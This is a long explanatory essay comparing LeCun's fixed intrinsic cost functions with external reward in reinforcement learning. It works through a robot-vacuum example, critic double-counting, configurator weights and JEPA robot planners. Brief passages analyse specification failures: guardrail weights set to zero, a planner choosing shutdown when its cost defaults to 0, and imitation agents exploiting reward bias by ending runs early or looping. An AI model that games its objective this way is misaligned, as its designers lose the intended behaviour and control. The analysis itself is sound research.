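# Fixed intrinsic cost functions as agent motivation, compared with external reward

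## Agents, costs, rewards and drives

A fixed intrinsic cost function is a built-in rule that gives each situation an artificial agent may encounter a number measuring how bad it is. Training never changes the rule. The agent acts to keep these numbers low, roughly as an animal acts to avoid pain and hunger. The more familiar approach in artificial intelligence is external reward, a signal the agent receives from outside after each action. Training shapes the agent's behaviour to maximise that reward.

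Yann LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) is the best-known proposal for an agent built around a fixed cost function. The design hard-wires this function, which plays the role of pain and hunger, and lets most of the other parts learn. Asking whether such a function gives an agent motives, and whether it differs from a reward in more than name, involves control engineering, machine learning, psychology and some moral philosophy. These fields use some of the same words for different things, so the terms need defining first.

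### A robot that plans

Consider a robot vacuum with a battery, a heat sensor in its casing and a charging dock in the utility room.

The robot is an agent, meaning that it takes in observations and chooses actions that affect what it observes next. Murphy (2025) describes this as a loop in *Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the field. The agent's policy is a rule that chooses an action based on the agent's internal state. The environment responds with a new observation, which the agent uses to update its state. The state is the agent's running estimate of its own condition and surroundings, which for the robot might include its position, its charge, the temperature of its casing and which doors are open. This estimate can be wrong. For example, a camera image of a door may match several doors in the house, so the robot has to work out from its recent movements which one it is facing.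 A cost function inside the robot takes this estimate as its input, since the robot has no other access to the house.

A world model is a learned component that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. LeCun says it enables an agent "to predict the consequences of its own actions", as O'Brien (2026) reports in *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*.

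With a world model and a cost function the robot can choose what to do by simulating futures. Suppose that the cost of a state is the fraction of the battery that is empty, plus 2 whenever the casing is hot. The robot is in the living room with 30% charge. Each step of driving or vacuuming uses up ten points of charge, and each step on the dock restores thirty. One route to the dock takes a single step but passes an open oven. The other goes through the hall and takes two. The world model predicts four steps ahead for each of three plans, and the cost function scores every predicted state:

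| Plan | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Summed cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep vacuuming | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.7 |
| Dock, past the oven | 2.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 3.5 |
| Dock, through the hall | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2.6 |

The robot sets off down the hall, but it carries out only the first step of the chosen plan before it observes again and repeats the comparison. If someone has shut the hall door in the meantime, the next predictions take that into account. Engineers call this procedure model-predictive control, and LeCun says the planning mode of his agent is essentially an instance of it. A real planner would search a very large space of action sequences instead of scoring three. Where the cost and the world model are smooth enough, it can calculate how a small change in each action would change the total cost and adjust the whole plan accordingly.

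The robot's program has no instruction to go home when the battery runs low. A programmer could have written one, but it would have failed once the hall door was shut. LeCun prefers objectives to programmed behaviour because the designer has less to write and the agent can find another way when conditions change. However, behaviour then depends on the world model as well as on the cost. If the robot's model has never learned that ovens are hot, it predicts a cool casing on the short route. The total for that route then drops from 3.5 to 1.5, and the robot drives past the oven even though its cost function hasn't changed.

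The four-step limit is also arbitrary. Over two steps, vacuuming and the hall route both cost 1.7, so the robot has no reason to prefer either. A critic solves this problem. It is a trained function that predicts future cost from a given state, so the planner can simulate a few steps and use the critic's prediction for the rest. In the example, a good critic would predict a cost of 2.0 over the next two steps for a robot in the living room with 10% charge, and 0.9 for a robot at the dock with the same charge. Adding these predictions to the two-step costs gives the four-step totals. The critic learns from experience and can be wrong, but the cost it is trained to predict is fixed.

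### Reward

In reinforcement learning, the agent receives a number, the reward, at each step, and a learning algorithm changes the policy to increase the expected sum of rewards. The agent need not have access to whatever produces the reward. A cleaning robot's owner might press a button on a phone when the floor looks clean, or a program might send a 1 each time the robot reaches its dock.

The sum is often a discounted one. If r is the reward at a given step and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1, the return from time t onwards is

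G(t) = r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + …

so that each further step of delay shrinks a reward by another factor of γ. Murphy works through a case that carries over directly to the robot. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 that lies fifteen steps away is worth 0.86 now, and one that lies seventeen steps away is worth 0.84, so the agent has a slight reason to take the shorter way. With γ at 0 the agent attends only to the immediate reward. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when the task has no end, provided that γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded. Another way to read γ is as a bet on survival: the agent behaves as if the interaction had a probability of 1 − γ of ending at the next step. If a step lasts a tenth of a second, a γ of 0.95 gives an effective horizon of about two seconds, which would be far too short for a robot that needs several minutes to reach its dock.

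In reinforcement learning, a state's value is the expected return from that state, and a critic is trained to estimate it. The critic in LeCun's design is similarly trained to estimate expected future costs, which suggests that the two frameworks are closely related.

Whether an agent plans is a separate question from where its evaluation comes from, and much of the appeal of LeCun's proposal comes from the planning. The simplest kind of reinforcement learning has no world model. The robot tries things, brushes against the oven, receives a low reward, and the algorithm makes that turn a little less likely. LeCun objects that this is slow and sometimes dangerous. A self-driving system may need thousands of trials to learn that taking a bend too fast ends badly, whereas a person anticipates the skid from an intuitive knowledge of physics. This is a fair objection to learning without a world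 model, but not to reward itself. A large branch of reinforcement learning, covered in a chapter by Murphy, uses world models, and a robot of that type can simulate the two routes and score them by predicted reward. An agent with a fixed cost can also act without planning. LeCun's agent has a reactive mode in which a policy produces the action directly, and he notes that improving such a policy by trying out varied actions in the world would amount to a classical reinforcement learning method.

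Even "external" reward can be treated as internal. Murphy describes the reward in one place as something the agent computes internally, by comparing its state with its goal, and a few pages later as a signal that the environment sends. The algorithms can work with either description.

### Final, instrumental, intrinsic

Philosophers separate final motivation, which aims at something for its own sake, from instrumental motivation, which aims at something for what it leads to. A simple test is whether the motivation remains when the thing no longer leads to that result. If the owner fits a solar panel that keeps the battery full, and the robot's world model reflects this, the robot stops planning to go to the dock, so its motivation to reach the dock was instrumental. Its final motivation, so far as a robot can have one, is to avoid an empty battery and a hot casing, because its cost function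 penalises those conditions directly.

A trained critic blurs the distinction between final and instrumental goals. After a robot has charged at its dock for a year, the critic predicts low costs for any state near the dock. If the owner unplugs the dock, those predictions persist until new experience corrects them, and the robot may meanwhile favour a spot where it can no longer charge. To an observer, this leftover instrumental attachment would look like a final one.

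Two research traditions use the word "intrinsic" differently. In LeCun's paper, an intrinsic cost is built into the agent and learning does not change it. Typical examples are costs on low battery and overheating. In most of reinforcement learning, and in psychology, where the term originated, intrinsic motivation means something closer to curiosity, such as exploring, playing or practising without any outside payoff. Murphy follows this second usage when he classes exploration bonuses as intrinsic motivation for "reward-free" learning. A cost on low battery is intrinsic only in the first sense. A novelty bonus is a curiosity signal, but it is hardly a fixed score for a state of the house, since the bonus for a room falls as the robot gets to know it. The two senses overlap in LeCun's design, which lists curiosity with hunger and pain among the drives a designer might build in. From here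 on, "intrinsic" means built in, and the second sense is called curiosity.

### Where the idea comes from

Costs come from optimal control, the branch of engineering that looks for the inputs to a machine or process that minimize a total cost. LeCun points out that the field has used models that predict the next state from the current state and a candidate action since the 1950s. Drives come from psychology. In *Principles of Behavior* (1943), the American psychologist Clark Hull held that a bodily need such as lack of food produces a drive, that the drive pushes the animal into activity, and that whatever activity reduces the drive becomes more likely the next time. The animal therefore learns from the reduction of a drive, which makes that reduction more like a reward than a cost that a planner consults in advance. The planning side has a separate source, also from 1943, in the work of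 the British psychologist Kenneth Craik, whom LeCun cites for the idea that minds carry models of the world. Reinforcement learning took the idea of reward from research on animal learning, and Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto did much to give it its modern mathematical form from the 1980s onwards. Control theorists and reinforcement learning researchers often describe the same set-up in different terms. Control theorists call the agent a controller and, as Murphy remarks, use costs instead of rewards.

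LeCun drew these strands together in 2022. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), a preview published four months before the paper, presents the plan as a regrouping of ideas from cognitive science, neuroscience, optimal control, reinforcement learning and older AI, and the paper itself disclaims priority for almost all of them. LeCun wanted an agent whose behaviour is driven by "intrinsic objectives, rather than by hard-wired programs, external supervision ...". The intrinsic cost is itself hard-wired, but LeCun's point is that the designer fixes only what counts as bad and leaves the agent to find out what to do about it. In lecture slides two years later, LeCun (2024) called the approach "objective-driven AI" and listed among its aims that systems should be controllable and safe by design rather than through later fine-tuning.

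LeCun left Meta in late 2025 for Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, a Paris-based company with a reported $1 billion in seed funding (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026). On its website, the company says it aims to build world models that let agents plan "subject to safety guardrails". In September 2026, its vice-president for world models, Michael Rabbat, said the company was in a "research and building phase" and was not discussing products in public (ClawBeat, *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets*, 2026).

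### Three questions

The robot's fixed cost function affects its behaviour only because a planner uses it to select actions. Turning a condition into a number is not enough for motivation, since a thermometer does that too. Whether the planner's use of the number counts as motivation depends on how much the word requires. The robot plainly has a steady tendency to bring about low-cost states. If motivation also requires some grasp of high-cost states as bad, it is not obvious that summing predicted numbers could provide that grasp.

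Negating every cost turns it into a reward, so the plan with the smallest total cost becomes the plan with the largest total reward. This equivalence holds only under certain conditions, and two functions that rank plans identically can still differ in who can change them and in whether the agent can access the signal. LeCun's contrast between intrinsic objectives and external rewards may therefore be more than a difference in vocabulary.

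An innate drive, such as hunger or pain, is an inherited mechanism that makes some conditions attractive or aversive before any learning. The robot example gives some reason to doubt that evaluation starts with such drives, and that everything an animal or a person later comes to treat as good, bad or to be done gets its content from them. An engineer assigned a cost of 2 to a hot casing. That number and the world model together determine which way the robot will go, but they don't settle whether the robot has any reason to go that way beyond the engineer's choice of number. LeCun would add social terms, including a cost that rises when nearby humans are in pain, so the same doubt applies to the robot's treatment of the people it lives with as well as to its upkeep.

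## How LeCun's intrinsic cost module works

The robot vacuum needed a state estimate, a world model, a cost function and a way to search through plans. LeCun's design has a module for each of these, plus a short-term memory and a configurator that sets up the other five for each task. LeCun assumes that all six are differentiable, meaning that the agent can calculate how much the cost would change if one module's output changed slightly.

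### One planning cycle

LeCun calls deliberate planning Mode-2, after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's "System 2", or slow and effortful thinking. One cycle has seven steps.

1. The perception module turns sensor readings into an estimate of the current state, s[0], and the cost module computes and stores the cost of that state.
2. The actor, the module that chooses actions, proposes a sequence of them.
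3. The world model predicts the state that follows the first action, then uses that prediction to get the next state, and so on up to s[T].
4. The cost module scores each predicted state, and the agent adds up the scores: F = C(s[1]) + C(s[2]) + … + C(s[T]).
5. The actor changes the proposed actions so as to lower F. Steps 2 to 5 may repeat many times.
6. The actor sends the first action, or the first few, to the motors.
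7. The memory stores the states and their costs, which later serve to train the critic.

In step 5, the agent adjusts the plan by working backwards through its predictions. Suppose the robot's plan contains a speed for each step, and driving faster drains more charge. The charge at step 4 of the plan depends on the charge at step 3, and so on back to the start. The agent follows this chain back to find the gradient, which is the rate at which F changes with each speed. It then shifts all the speeds slightly in the direction that lowers F.

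This method would fail with the vacuum's penalty for a hot casing, which jumps from 0 to 2 at some temperature and is flat on either side. Its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so the planner can't use it to tell which way is cooler. A designer could instead use a penalty that rises steadily with temperature. LeCun also allows for other search methods, such as dynamic programming and tree search, when gradients fail.

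Two other features of the cycle affect behaviour without changing the cost. The world model may predict several futures for the same actions, and the actor can then minimise either the average cost or a mixture of its average and variance. Two agents with identical costs could therefore differ in how much risk they take. Planning also occupies the agent's only world model, so LeCun has the agent train a reactive policy to imitate its earlier plans. The policy acts without computing the cost, so the resulting habits reflect the costs that applied when the agent made those plans.

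### The cost and its terms

The cost of a state has a fixed part, the intrinsic cost IC, and a trainable part, the critic TC:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC(s) = u₁·IC₁(s) + u₂·IC₂(s) + … + uₖ·ICₖ(s)

TC(s) = v₁·TC₁(s) + v₂·TC₂(s) + … + vₗ·TCₗ(s)

Each term contributes one drive, and the weights u and v set how much each drive counts. For a robot, LeCun's first intrinsic terms cover the machine's own condition: overload from external forces, dangerous heat, chemicals or voltages, excessive power consumption and low energy reserves. Other terms help the robot learn skills. A legged robot might have a lower cost when standing, which would push it to learn to walk. The social terms lower the cost when the robot is with people, when people praise it and when people nearby are happy, and raise it when people nearby are in pain. Curiosity and a drive to have visible effects on the world partly serve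 to give the world model more varied experience. Meta AI's preview adds a term for violating hard-coded behavioural constraints.

Some intrinsic cost terms are far easier to write than others. A force-overload term can subtract a threshold from a sensor reading, but a term for someone else's pain requires the robot to learn a state representation that includes that pain.

LeCun insists that neither learning nor outside intervention should be able to modify the intrinsic cost, to prevent "behavioral collapse or an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". He doesn't explain how the collapse would happen, but the design suggests one way. If the cost function's parameters were trainable, the gradients that adjust the actions could also adjust those parameters. Shrinking them all to zero would lower the total cost more surely than any action in the world, and would leave the agent with no preference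 between states.

### Training the critic

During planning, the intrinsic cost module writes triplets into the memory: a time τ, the state s(τ) and its intrinsic cost IC(s(τ)). The agent may have perceived the state or only imagined it. To train the critic, the agent retrieves an old state together with the cost stored for a moment δ steps later, and adjusts the critic to reduce the squared error

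‖IC(s(τ+δ)) − TC(s(τ))‖²

If the vacuum was in the living room with 30% charge and had 10% two steps later, the stored cost for the later step was 0.9. With δ set to 2, the critic learns to output 0.9 for the earlier state.

That number is a forecast of the cost at a single later moment, whereas the vacuum's critic in the earlier example forecast the total over several steps. LeCun mentions expected discounted future costs as a more complex target but doesn't choose between the options. Meta AI's preview had already listed exactly how to train the critic as an unresolved question.

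The critic also lets the configurator steer the agent towards subgoals. LeCun's example is a learned cost that measures how far the world is from satisfying a condition such as "is the nut set on the screw?" He also describes an agent that watches expert teachers, infers the objective their behaviour seems to serve and adds it to its critic. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023), a set of lecture notes on the proposal, models the influence of culture, norms and other people as changes in the critic.

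A critic that only predicts the intrinsic cost cannot give the agent new goals, however much it learns, but one that copies a teacher's objective can. For example, a robot that learns from watching its owner to stay out of the nursery gains a cost that may have no basis in any built-in drive. Because C(s) adds the intrinsic and learned costs together, the planner treats this new cost exactly as it treats the cost of a flat battery.

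### What "non-trainable" covers

Only the functions IC₁ to ICₖ, a small part of the agent, are immutable. The perception module, world model, critic and reactive policy all learn, and the configurator sets the weights on the cost functions.

Changing the weights can reverse a decision even when the cost terms stay the same. The vacuum took the hall because the heat penalty of 2 brought the total cost of the route past the oven to 3.5, against 2.6 for the hall. If the configurator lowers the weight on heat from 2 to 1, perhaps because guests are due and the vacuum needs to get back to work sooner, the oven route's total falls to 2.5, and the vacuum takes that route instead.

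LeCun warns that complex modulation of the intrinsic cost could make the basic drives hard to control, including terms that act as safety guardrails, and suggests that the configurator should only adjust the weights. But setting a guardrail's weight to zero would still switch it off. A designer could prevent this by setting a positive minimum for certain weights or holding them constant, though LeCun's equations include no such limits.

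An agent with shifting weights can still have one fixed motivation, depending on what shifts them. If each weight is a fixed function of the state, so that charge matters more as the battery runs down, then the weighted sum is also a fixed function of the state. The agent therefore has a single unchanging cost, though one more complicated than a plain sum.

If the weights change with the task, the agent has a fixed list of concerns but no fixed way of trading them off. As long as no weight is negative, a plan that does better on one term and no worse on the rest can't have a higher total cost. The hall route beats further vacuuming on charge, 2.6 to 3.7, and ties with it on heat, so the robot prefers the hall whenever charge has any weight. The hall and the oven are each better on different terms, as in most hard choices, so which one the robot prefers depends on the weights the configurator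 sets.

A configurator that learns also needs a standard for which weights are good. Training it to minimise the weighted intrinsic cost would fail, as training the cost itself would, because it could set every weight to zero. The designer would need a reference set of weights that the configurator can't alter, and would have to judge the configurator by how low its settings keep the cost over time, measured with those reference weights. An agent built this way would have one fixed final motivation, and its task weights would be a means to it. LeCun writes that the agent's ultimate goal is to minimise intrinsic cost over the long run, which sounds like such a reference, but his equations define intrinsic cost using the adjustable weights. He calls the configurator the "most mysterious" part of the proposal and leaves open how it could learn to break a task into subgoals.

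### Counting late costs repeatedly

The total F includes C(s) at every predicted step, and C(s) includes the critic. If the critic accurately predicts all the intrinsic cost still to come after each step, F counts later costs more than once. Take two three-step plans, with every weight at 1 and no costs after the third step. Plan A has intrinsic costs of 4, 0 and 0, and Plan B has 0, 0 and 2. The critic adds nothing to Plan A, so its F is 4. It adds 2 at each of Plan B's first two steps, which brings F to 6. An agent that minimizes F therefore chooses Plan A, although its intrinsic cost is twice as high.

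| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, intrinsic cost | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Plan A, critic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plan B, intrinsic cost | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Plan B, critic | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

Plan A scores 4 and plan B scores 6, so the agent chooses A, even though B's true cost is half as large. A cost at step t enters the total t times, once as itself and once in the critic's forecast at each of the t − 1 steps before it. Later costs therefore weigh more, which is the reverse of discounting. The vacuum would make the same mistake and take the hot route, because more of the hall route's cost comes later. With the original weight of 2 on heat, the route past the oven would score 4.4 and the hall route 5.6.

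The problem comes from reading the equations literally and assuming one possible critic, but LeCun leaves the critic's target open. If the critic forecasts only the next step's cost, plans A and B tie at 4. If it forecasts discounted future costs, B wins again when the discount factor is below about 0.62. A critic that measures progress towards a subgoal, rather than forecasting intrinsic cost, doesn't repeat any cost.

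Engineers usually avoid the problem by adding the critic only at the end:

F = IC(s[1]) + … + IC(s[T]) + TC(s[T])

With a two-step horizon, plan A then correctly scores 4 and plan B scores 2. Leaving out the critic would also stop the repetition, but the planner would then ignore everything beyond its horizon. *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2022) describes such a planner as myopic and calls a critic added at the end a "terminal value function". *The Value of Planning for Infinite-Horizon Model Predictive Control* (2021) describes the same remedy for costs, and *TD-MPC2* (2023) uses it with rewards.

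It is also possible to consult the critic at every step without repetition. *Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses a sum in which the intermediate forecasts cancel. In the notation used here, and without discounting, each step contributes

IC(s[t]) + TC(s[t]) − TC(s[t−1])

Over the whole plan, every forecast except the first and the last cancels out. The first is the forecast for the starting state, which is the same for every plan, so it doesn't affect the choice.

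### What researchers have built

Since 2022, researchers have tested the planning cycle far more than the cost module. Many of their systems use LeCun's preferred type of world model, a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). In a JEPA, an encoder turns each image into a set of numbers called a representation, and a predictor forecasts the next representation rather than the next image's pixels.

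Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video. LeCun was one of the team. They then froze the encoder and trained a predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, on under 62 hours of video of a robot arm, with no rewards and no labels for which attempts had succeeded. To set the arm a task, the experimenter supplies a photograph of the desired result. The planner minimises the distance between the representation it predicts after the last action and the representation of the photograph:

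‖ẑ(T) − z(goal)‖₁

The double bars with a subscript 1 stand for the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of numbers. The planner uses the cross-entropy method instead of gradients. It samples several hundred action sequences, keeps the best, samples new ones around those and repeats. Choosing one action took about 16 seconds.

The team tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data. It reached the target position in every trial, and it grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%. It succeeded more often at picking up an object and placing it elsewhere, but for that task the experimenters did the configurator's job by hand. They supplied two extra photographs, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination, and the system switched between them after a set number of steps.

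*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) reports that the same planner never managed to pick up and place an object when given only the final photograph. The arm sometimes has to move further from the state in the photograph before it can approach it. This temporarily raises the cost, so a planner that looks only a short way ahead avoids it. The paper adds a second world model that predicts over longer stretches of time. This model plans a path towards the photograph, and the first predicted state on that path becomes the target for the shorter-range model.

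| Planner | Photographs supplied | Pick and place, cup | Pick and place, box | Drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2-AC, tested by Assran and colleagues | 3 | 80% | 65% | not tested |
| V-JEPA 2-AC, tested by *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* | 1 | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| The same with a second level | 1 | 70% | 60% | 70% |

The last two rows are directly comparable because both use the same lower-level design, trained on the same data. The top row comes from a different set of trials.

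Two papers from October 2026 improve the world model but keep this type of cost. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, including LeCun, 2026) gave each level of the hierarchy its own representation and searched for actions by gradient descent, as the 2022 paper had envisaged. Its bottom level is the model from *LeWorldModel* (2026), which could plan only over short horizons. In a simulated maze with a four-legged robot, using three levels raised success from 18% to 73%. The higher levels dropped the details of the leg positions but kept the robot's location, which made distance to the goal a better guide to progress along the corridors. The group tested planning on real-robot data only against recordings. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) kept the cost the same while scaling the predictor up to 8 billion parameters, and found that success on a real arm tended to rise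 with model size. In object-handling tasks, only models with at least 2 billion parameters kept the gripper closed after a grasp, while smaller ones often dropped the object.

None of these robot planners has a built-in drive. The distance formula is fixed in the narrow sense that it isn't trained, but its target comes from outside and changes with every photograph. In LeCun's equations, the distance belongs with the subgoal terms of TC, which leaves IC empty. V-JEPA 2-AC and RoboJEPA also score only the final predicted state, so two plans that end in the same predicted state get the same score even if one presses the gripper hard against the table on the way. V-JEPA 2-AC does limit each movement to about 13 centimetres, but this restricts the search and is there because the predictor has seen few larger movements. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) says LeCun's cost module evaluates each imagined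 future, then illustrates planning with this same distance to a goal.

*Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) moves further from a fixed cost. A plain distance can have many local minima, where every small change makes the plan look worse even though a much better one exists. The paper therefore trains the representation so that distance approximates the remaining cost of reaching the goal. In effect, the planner minimises a critic with no underlying intrinsic cost.

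Even a sound cost can fail when a planner applies it to predictions. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well the costs that such planners use separate successful outcomes from failures, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, the cost scored 0.94 when applied to images of what had happened and 0.54 when applied to the model's predictions. In one case the model predicted that an action would open a door, but the door stayed half open. Searching more widely doesn't help, because it turns up more plans that the model overrates. Averaging actions from recorded demonstrations, without the model, solved 127 of 168 new tasks, while using the model to choose among the demonstrations solved at most 87. In other settings, the cost could identify good plans but the search missed them. In 17 of 20 failures on a block-pushing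 task, a known solution had a lower cost than any of the planner's recorded candidates. A built-in term for heat or force would face both problems, since the planner would apply it to the same predictions and search with the same methods.

Plan2Explore, a world-model agent that Ramanan Sekar and colleagues published in 2020, before LeCun's paper, has one kind of built-in drive, a form of curiosity. It generates its own reward for visiting states about which several learned predictors disagree, and it learns to explore by reinforcement learning inside the world model.

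The closest match to LeCun's guardrail terms comes from navigation research. *Navigation World Models* (2024) combines similarity to a target image with a large penalty for any plan that uses a forbidden action or passes through an unsafe state, such as the edge of a cliff. *OpenNWM* (2026) adds terms for the safety of predicted states and for whether the robot can physically carry out the actions. Like LeCun's summed cost, these penalties cover states along the way as well as the destination. *JEPA-Shield* (2026) instead uses a learned model to infer from camera images which states are unsafe, and allows for uncertainty in its predictions. The designer does not have to define every hazard in advance, but further training could change what the robot treats as dangerous. LeCun wanted to prevent this kind of drift by making the intrinsic cost immutable.

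## When minimising cost equals maximising reward

LeCun offers intrinsic cost as an alternative to external reward, but also remarks in passing that a cost is a negative reward. Changing the sign turns a cost into an equivalent reward, provided both agents add up their values in the same way and over the same period.

### Changing the sign

Suppose that a cost-minimising agent incurs a cost c(t) at each step, and that a reward-maximising agent in the same situation receives r(t) = −c(t). Both run for T steps and use the same discount factor γ. The reward agent's return is then

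r(1) + γ·r(2) + … + γᵀ⁻¹·r(T) = −[c(1) + γ·c(2) + … + γᵀ⁻¹·c(T)]

which is minus the cost agent's total. When outcomes are uncertain, each agent averages over them, and the average of negated numbers is the negated average. A policy whose expected cost is 3 lower than another's therefore has an expected return 3 higher. Policies that tie on cost also tie on reward, so the two agents have exactly the same best policies.

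The robot vacuum's three plans had summed costs of 3.7, 3.5 and 2.6. As rewards these become −3.7, −3.5 and −2.6, so the hall route, which had the lowest cost, has the highest reward. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number would also preserve the order, just as converting prices into another currency doesn't change which shop is cheapest.

The proof covers agents that choose actions only by their average outcome. LeCun's planner may also penalise variance, in which case the reward agent needs the same penalty to make the same choices.

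### The zero point

Suppose each step costs the vacuum 1, and it can either finish a job in five steps or give up after one. Finishing costs 5 in total and giving up costs 1, so the vacuum gives up. If a programmer then subtracts 2 from the cost of every step, each step costs −1. Finishing now totals −5 and giving up totals −1, so the vacuum finishes the job.

Subtracting k from every step lowers the total of an N-step plan by kN. If all plans have the same length, their totals fall equally and their order stays the same. If the lengths differ, the totals of longer plans fall more. In the example, the longer plan has the lower total once k exceeds 1. With k at 2, the robot also has no reason to finish the job, because wasting a sixth step would lower the total to −6.

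The constant is harmless if the agent minimises its average cost per step, since every average falls by k. It is also harmless in a discounted task that never ends, since every total falls by k/(1 − γ). Reinforcement learning allows the same choice of objectives. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) lists a finite sum, a discounted sum and an average per step.

LeCun uses both averages and sums. The agent's overall objective is to stay in states with the lowest average "energy", his word for the output of the cost module, while the planner minimises the total over the predicted steps. For plans of equal length these objectives agree, because the average is the total divided by the number of steps. They can disagree when the agent affects how long the run lasts. In the original example, stopping and finishing both average 1 per step, so an agent that minimises the average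 has no preference between them, while one that minimises the total will stop.

Even a planner that always looks T steps ahead can have this problem, because its cost function must still assign a number to whatever follows a shutdown. In the vacuum's cost function, a flat battery costs 1 per step. If the programmer forgot to handle a switched-off robot and the software returned 0, switching off would cost 0 and the hall route 2.6, so the planner would choose to switch off. The programmer can instead treat the end of a run as a state that lasts forever and has its own cost. Subtracting the constant from that cost too makes the change harmless again.

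### Agents that stop early or never finish

The zero-point problem arises in imitation learning, where an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations instead of a hand-written reward. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a classifier learns to distinguish the expert's moves from the agent's. The agent's reward for a move increases with D, the classifier's estimate of the probability that the move came from the expert. One common version of the reward, −log(1 − D), is never negative, while another, log D, is never positive. Both rank any two moves the same way, but a longer run raises the agent's total under the first and lowers it under the second.

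In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) worked through a case with two ordinary states and a goal. The expert moves from the first state to the second and then to the goal. With an ideal classifier, the positive reward is about 0.30 for the first move, 0.48 for the move to the goal and almost nothing for going back to the first state. At a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's path earns 0.77 in total. An agent that goes back once before finishing earns 1.06, so imitating the expert exactly is not the best policy.

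Even a positive reward that carries no information about the expert can teach a task. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the classifier's output at 0.5, so that every move received the same reward, and trained an agent on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose run ends if it falls into a bad pose. The agent reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than one that copied the expert's moves directly. It had learned to stay up because falling ended the reward. A positive reward failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations, on a simulated robot arm that had to reach or push a block as quickly as possible. When the classifier also learned a reward for the end state, the arm soon learned to imitate the demonstrations.

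That remedy is less useful when a run can end in several ways. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, tested agents in small grid worlds. In one, opening any of four coloured doors ended the run, but only the red door counted as success. In worlds with such false endings, agents with the negative reward settled on poor policies, since any ending stopped the penalties. Agents with a learned end-state reward also did poorly, apparently because they failed to tell a good ending from a bad one. When reaching the goal was the only way to end a run, agents learned the task from the negative reward even without a trained classifier.

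Jena and colleagues recommend the reward log D − log(1 − D), which is positive for moves that look expert and negative for the rest. It did better in their grid worlds, but Kostrikov and colleagues had already found a weakness in it. Early in training, the classifier can easily distinguish the agent's clumsy moves from the expert's, so the rewards are mostly negative and the agent often learns to end the run.

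*DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for such algorithms, includes a simple test of the bias. The agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or go to a third state that ends the run. In one version every reward is +1, so the agent should keep moving between the two states. In the other every reward is −1, so it should end the run as soon as it can. Adding 2 to each reward in the second version turns it into the first and so reverses the best policy.

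These cases also show why the sign of a signal is poor evidence about whether an agent is badly off. LeCun associates high cost with pain and low or negative cost with pleasure. If a vacuum never shuts down, a programmer could subtract 100 from all its costs and so turn its pain into pleasure by this standard, without changing any of its choices. When the agent can end the run, zero separates states it would choose to stay in from states it would end the run to leave. But this only compares a state with the ending, and the programmer also chose the ending's value, perhaps by leaving it at a default.

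### Level and change

An agent can count hunger as a cost for as long as it lasts, or it can receive a reward when hunger falls. LeCun's intrinsic cost works the first way, and Hull's drive-reduction theory the second. Keramati and Gutkin (2014) proved in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* that the two approaches lead to the same behaviour if the agent discounts the future.

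They describe the body as a point whose coordinates are quantities such as glucose level and temperature. The drive D is the distance between this point and a setpoint, the body's ideal condition, where D is 0. The reward at each step is the fall in drive:

r(t) = D(t) − D(t+1)

The discounted sum of rewards is therefore

[D(0) − D(1)] + γ·[D(1) − D(2)] + γ²·[D(2) − D(3)] + …

Each later drive appears twice. D(1), for example, appears once with a factor of −1 and once with a factor of γ. Collecting these pairs gives

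D(0) − (1 − γ)·[D(1) + γ·D(2) + γ²·D(3) + …]

Because the starting drive D(0) is the same for every policy and 1 − γ is positive, the agent maximises discounted reward by minimising the discounted sum of later drives.

Take an animal with a starting drive of 10 and a discount factor of 0.9. It can eat at once, or stay hungry for two steps and then eat:

| | Drive, steps 0 to 3 | Discounted sum of later drives | Discounted reward |
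|---|---|---|---|
| Eats at once | 10, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Waits two steps | 10, 10, 10, 0 | 19 | 8.1 |

Without discounting, both courses earn a total reward of 10, because the drive falls by 10 either way. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals must discount future rewards to keep their bodies stable, but this follows only if the animal's reward is a fall in drive. The later drives sum to 0 if the animal eats at once and 20 otherwise, so an animal that minimised this sum would eat at once without any discounting.

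Their illustration makes this point less clear. They liken the drive to height on an hour-long hill walk between two fixed points, and say that without discounting the summed height depends only on those points. That is true of the net descent, but the summed height also depends on how long the walker spends at each height, so it is lower for someone who spends most of the hour at the bottom.

The proof also assumes that every path ends at the setpoint. If a planner looks only N steps ahead, the discounted reward equals

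D(0) − (1 − γ)·(discounted sum of later drives) − γᴺ·D(N)

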